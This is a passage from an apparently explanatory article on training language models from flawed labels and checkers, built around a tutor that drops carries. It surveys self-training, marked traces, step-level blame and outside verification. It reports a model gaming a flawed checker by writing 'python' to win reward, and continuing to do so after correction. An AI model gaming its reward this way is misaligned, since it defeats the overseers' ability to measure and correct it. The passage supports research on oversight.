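- it matches the answer that has been most common over the training so far.

When half of the problems had wrong labels that the model would almost never produce itself, this raised the average score on six maths tests from 36.1% to 44.9%. These labels waste data but don't reward wrong answers. Wrong labels that the model does produce are more harmful, and with them the average gain across all noise levels was 3.9 points.

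The theory behind the method assumes that the right answer starts out more likely than the wrong label. A student that has begun to drop carries could break this assumption. Its most common answer to 251 × 13 might be 3,163, and that answer might have a rising share and a consistent history. The method would then replace a correct label with 3,163.

Training on majority answers alone is even riskier. In one run that Gupta and Joshi describe, the accuracy of the rewards fell from about 80% to 48% within 260 steps, while the reward kept rising.

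### Marking, contrasting and correcting wrong traces

Wrong traces can also be useful if the student can distinguish them from correct ones. In *Can LLMs Learn from Previous Mistakes?*, Tong and colleagues (2024) put a "correct" or "incorrect" label before each trace and trained on both kinds. The student can then learn what mistakes look like, and users can ask for correct solutions. This resembles inoculation prompting, except that the label describes a particular trace.

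Random errors in the labels would probably average out, because most traces marked as correct would still be correct. But if whoever marks the traces doesn't know about carries, they will mark every trace that drops a carry as correct, and the student will learn to drop carries as part of doing the task well.

A second approach trains the student to prefer right traces to wrong ones. *RL on Incorrect Synthetic Data* (Setlur et al., 2024) found that this works best when training can identify which steps caused the error. One way to identify them is to restart the solution from different points and compare how often it succeeds. Suppose a model gets 251 × 13 right in 8 out of 10 attempts from the beginning, but in only 1 out of 10 that continue from the row 653. Writing 653 has lowered the chance of success by 0.7, so training should make that step less likely and leave the correct steps alone.

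Assigning blame this way requires many extra attempts and a correct answer key. If the key came from the no-carry tutor, 3,163 would count as a correct answer. Writing 653 would then raise the chance of success, and training would reinforce the mistake.

Reinforcement learning with a checker is now the most common form of this approach, since it makes accepted attempts more likely and rejected ones less likely. Gupta and Joshi survey studies in which the two kinds of mistake had very different effects. When one study flipped the rewards on 40% of questions, Qwen2.5-7B still reached 72.0% on MATH-500, compared with 75.9% with correct rewards, though Llama-3.1-8B collapsed at 30%. In another study, on arithmetic tasks, the checker wrongly accepted answers that contained the word "python". The model learned to exploit this, and its accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% with a correct checker.

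The third approach shows the student an error together with its correction. Ye and colleagues (2024), in *Physics of Language Models: Part 2.2*, trained small models from scratch on generated school maths problems. Some solutions contained a wrong step, a marker retracting it, and then the right step. These models became more accurate than models trained on the same amount of error-free data. The 2026 work on structured reasoning uses a variant that leaves the wrong attempt out of the loss.

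Ye and colleagues used a program to insert errors, so they always knew where each error was and what should follow it. The no-carry tutor could write similar demonstrations for miscopied digits but would never correct a missing carry. A student of this tutor might become very good at catching slips and still get every carry problem wrong.

### Information from outside the overseer

As with the no-carry tutor, the data alone can't show that a consistent mistake is a mistake, but a modest amount of outside information can be enough if it is applied to the right examples. Gupta and Joshi describe a method that accepts a model's majority answer only if the model can support it with a proof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Students trained this way did almost as well as students trained with correct answers, averaging 35.40 across nine tests compared with 35.56. In another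 study, correct labels for 20% of the problems prevented a collapse in training when the researchers chose the problems deliberately, but not when they chose them at random.

A student that has found a mistake it can exploit in the checker needs more correction. To prevent a collapse, researchers had to use a reliable checker on every second training step, and even then the student kept producing the words that fooled the flawed one.

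A second overseer can help choose what to check, even if it isn't better than the first. Suppose another tutor always carries correctly but gets every problem wrong when the multiplier ends in 9. The two tutors' answers will differ on nearly all the problems that either gets wrong, and a few calculator checks on each kind of problem will show which tutor to trust there. This works only because the tutors make different mistakes. If the second tutor had learned multiplication from the first, both would answer 3,163, and there would be no disagreement to prompt a check.
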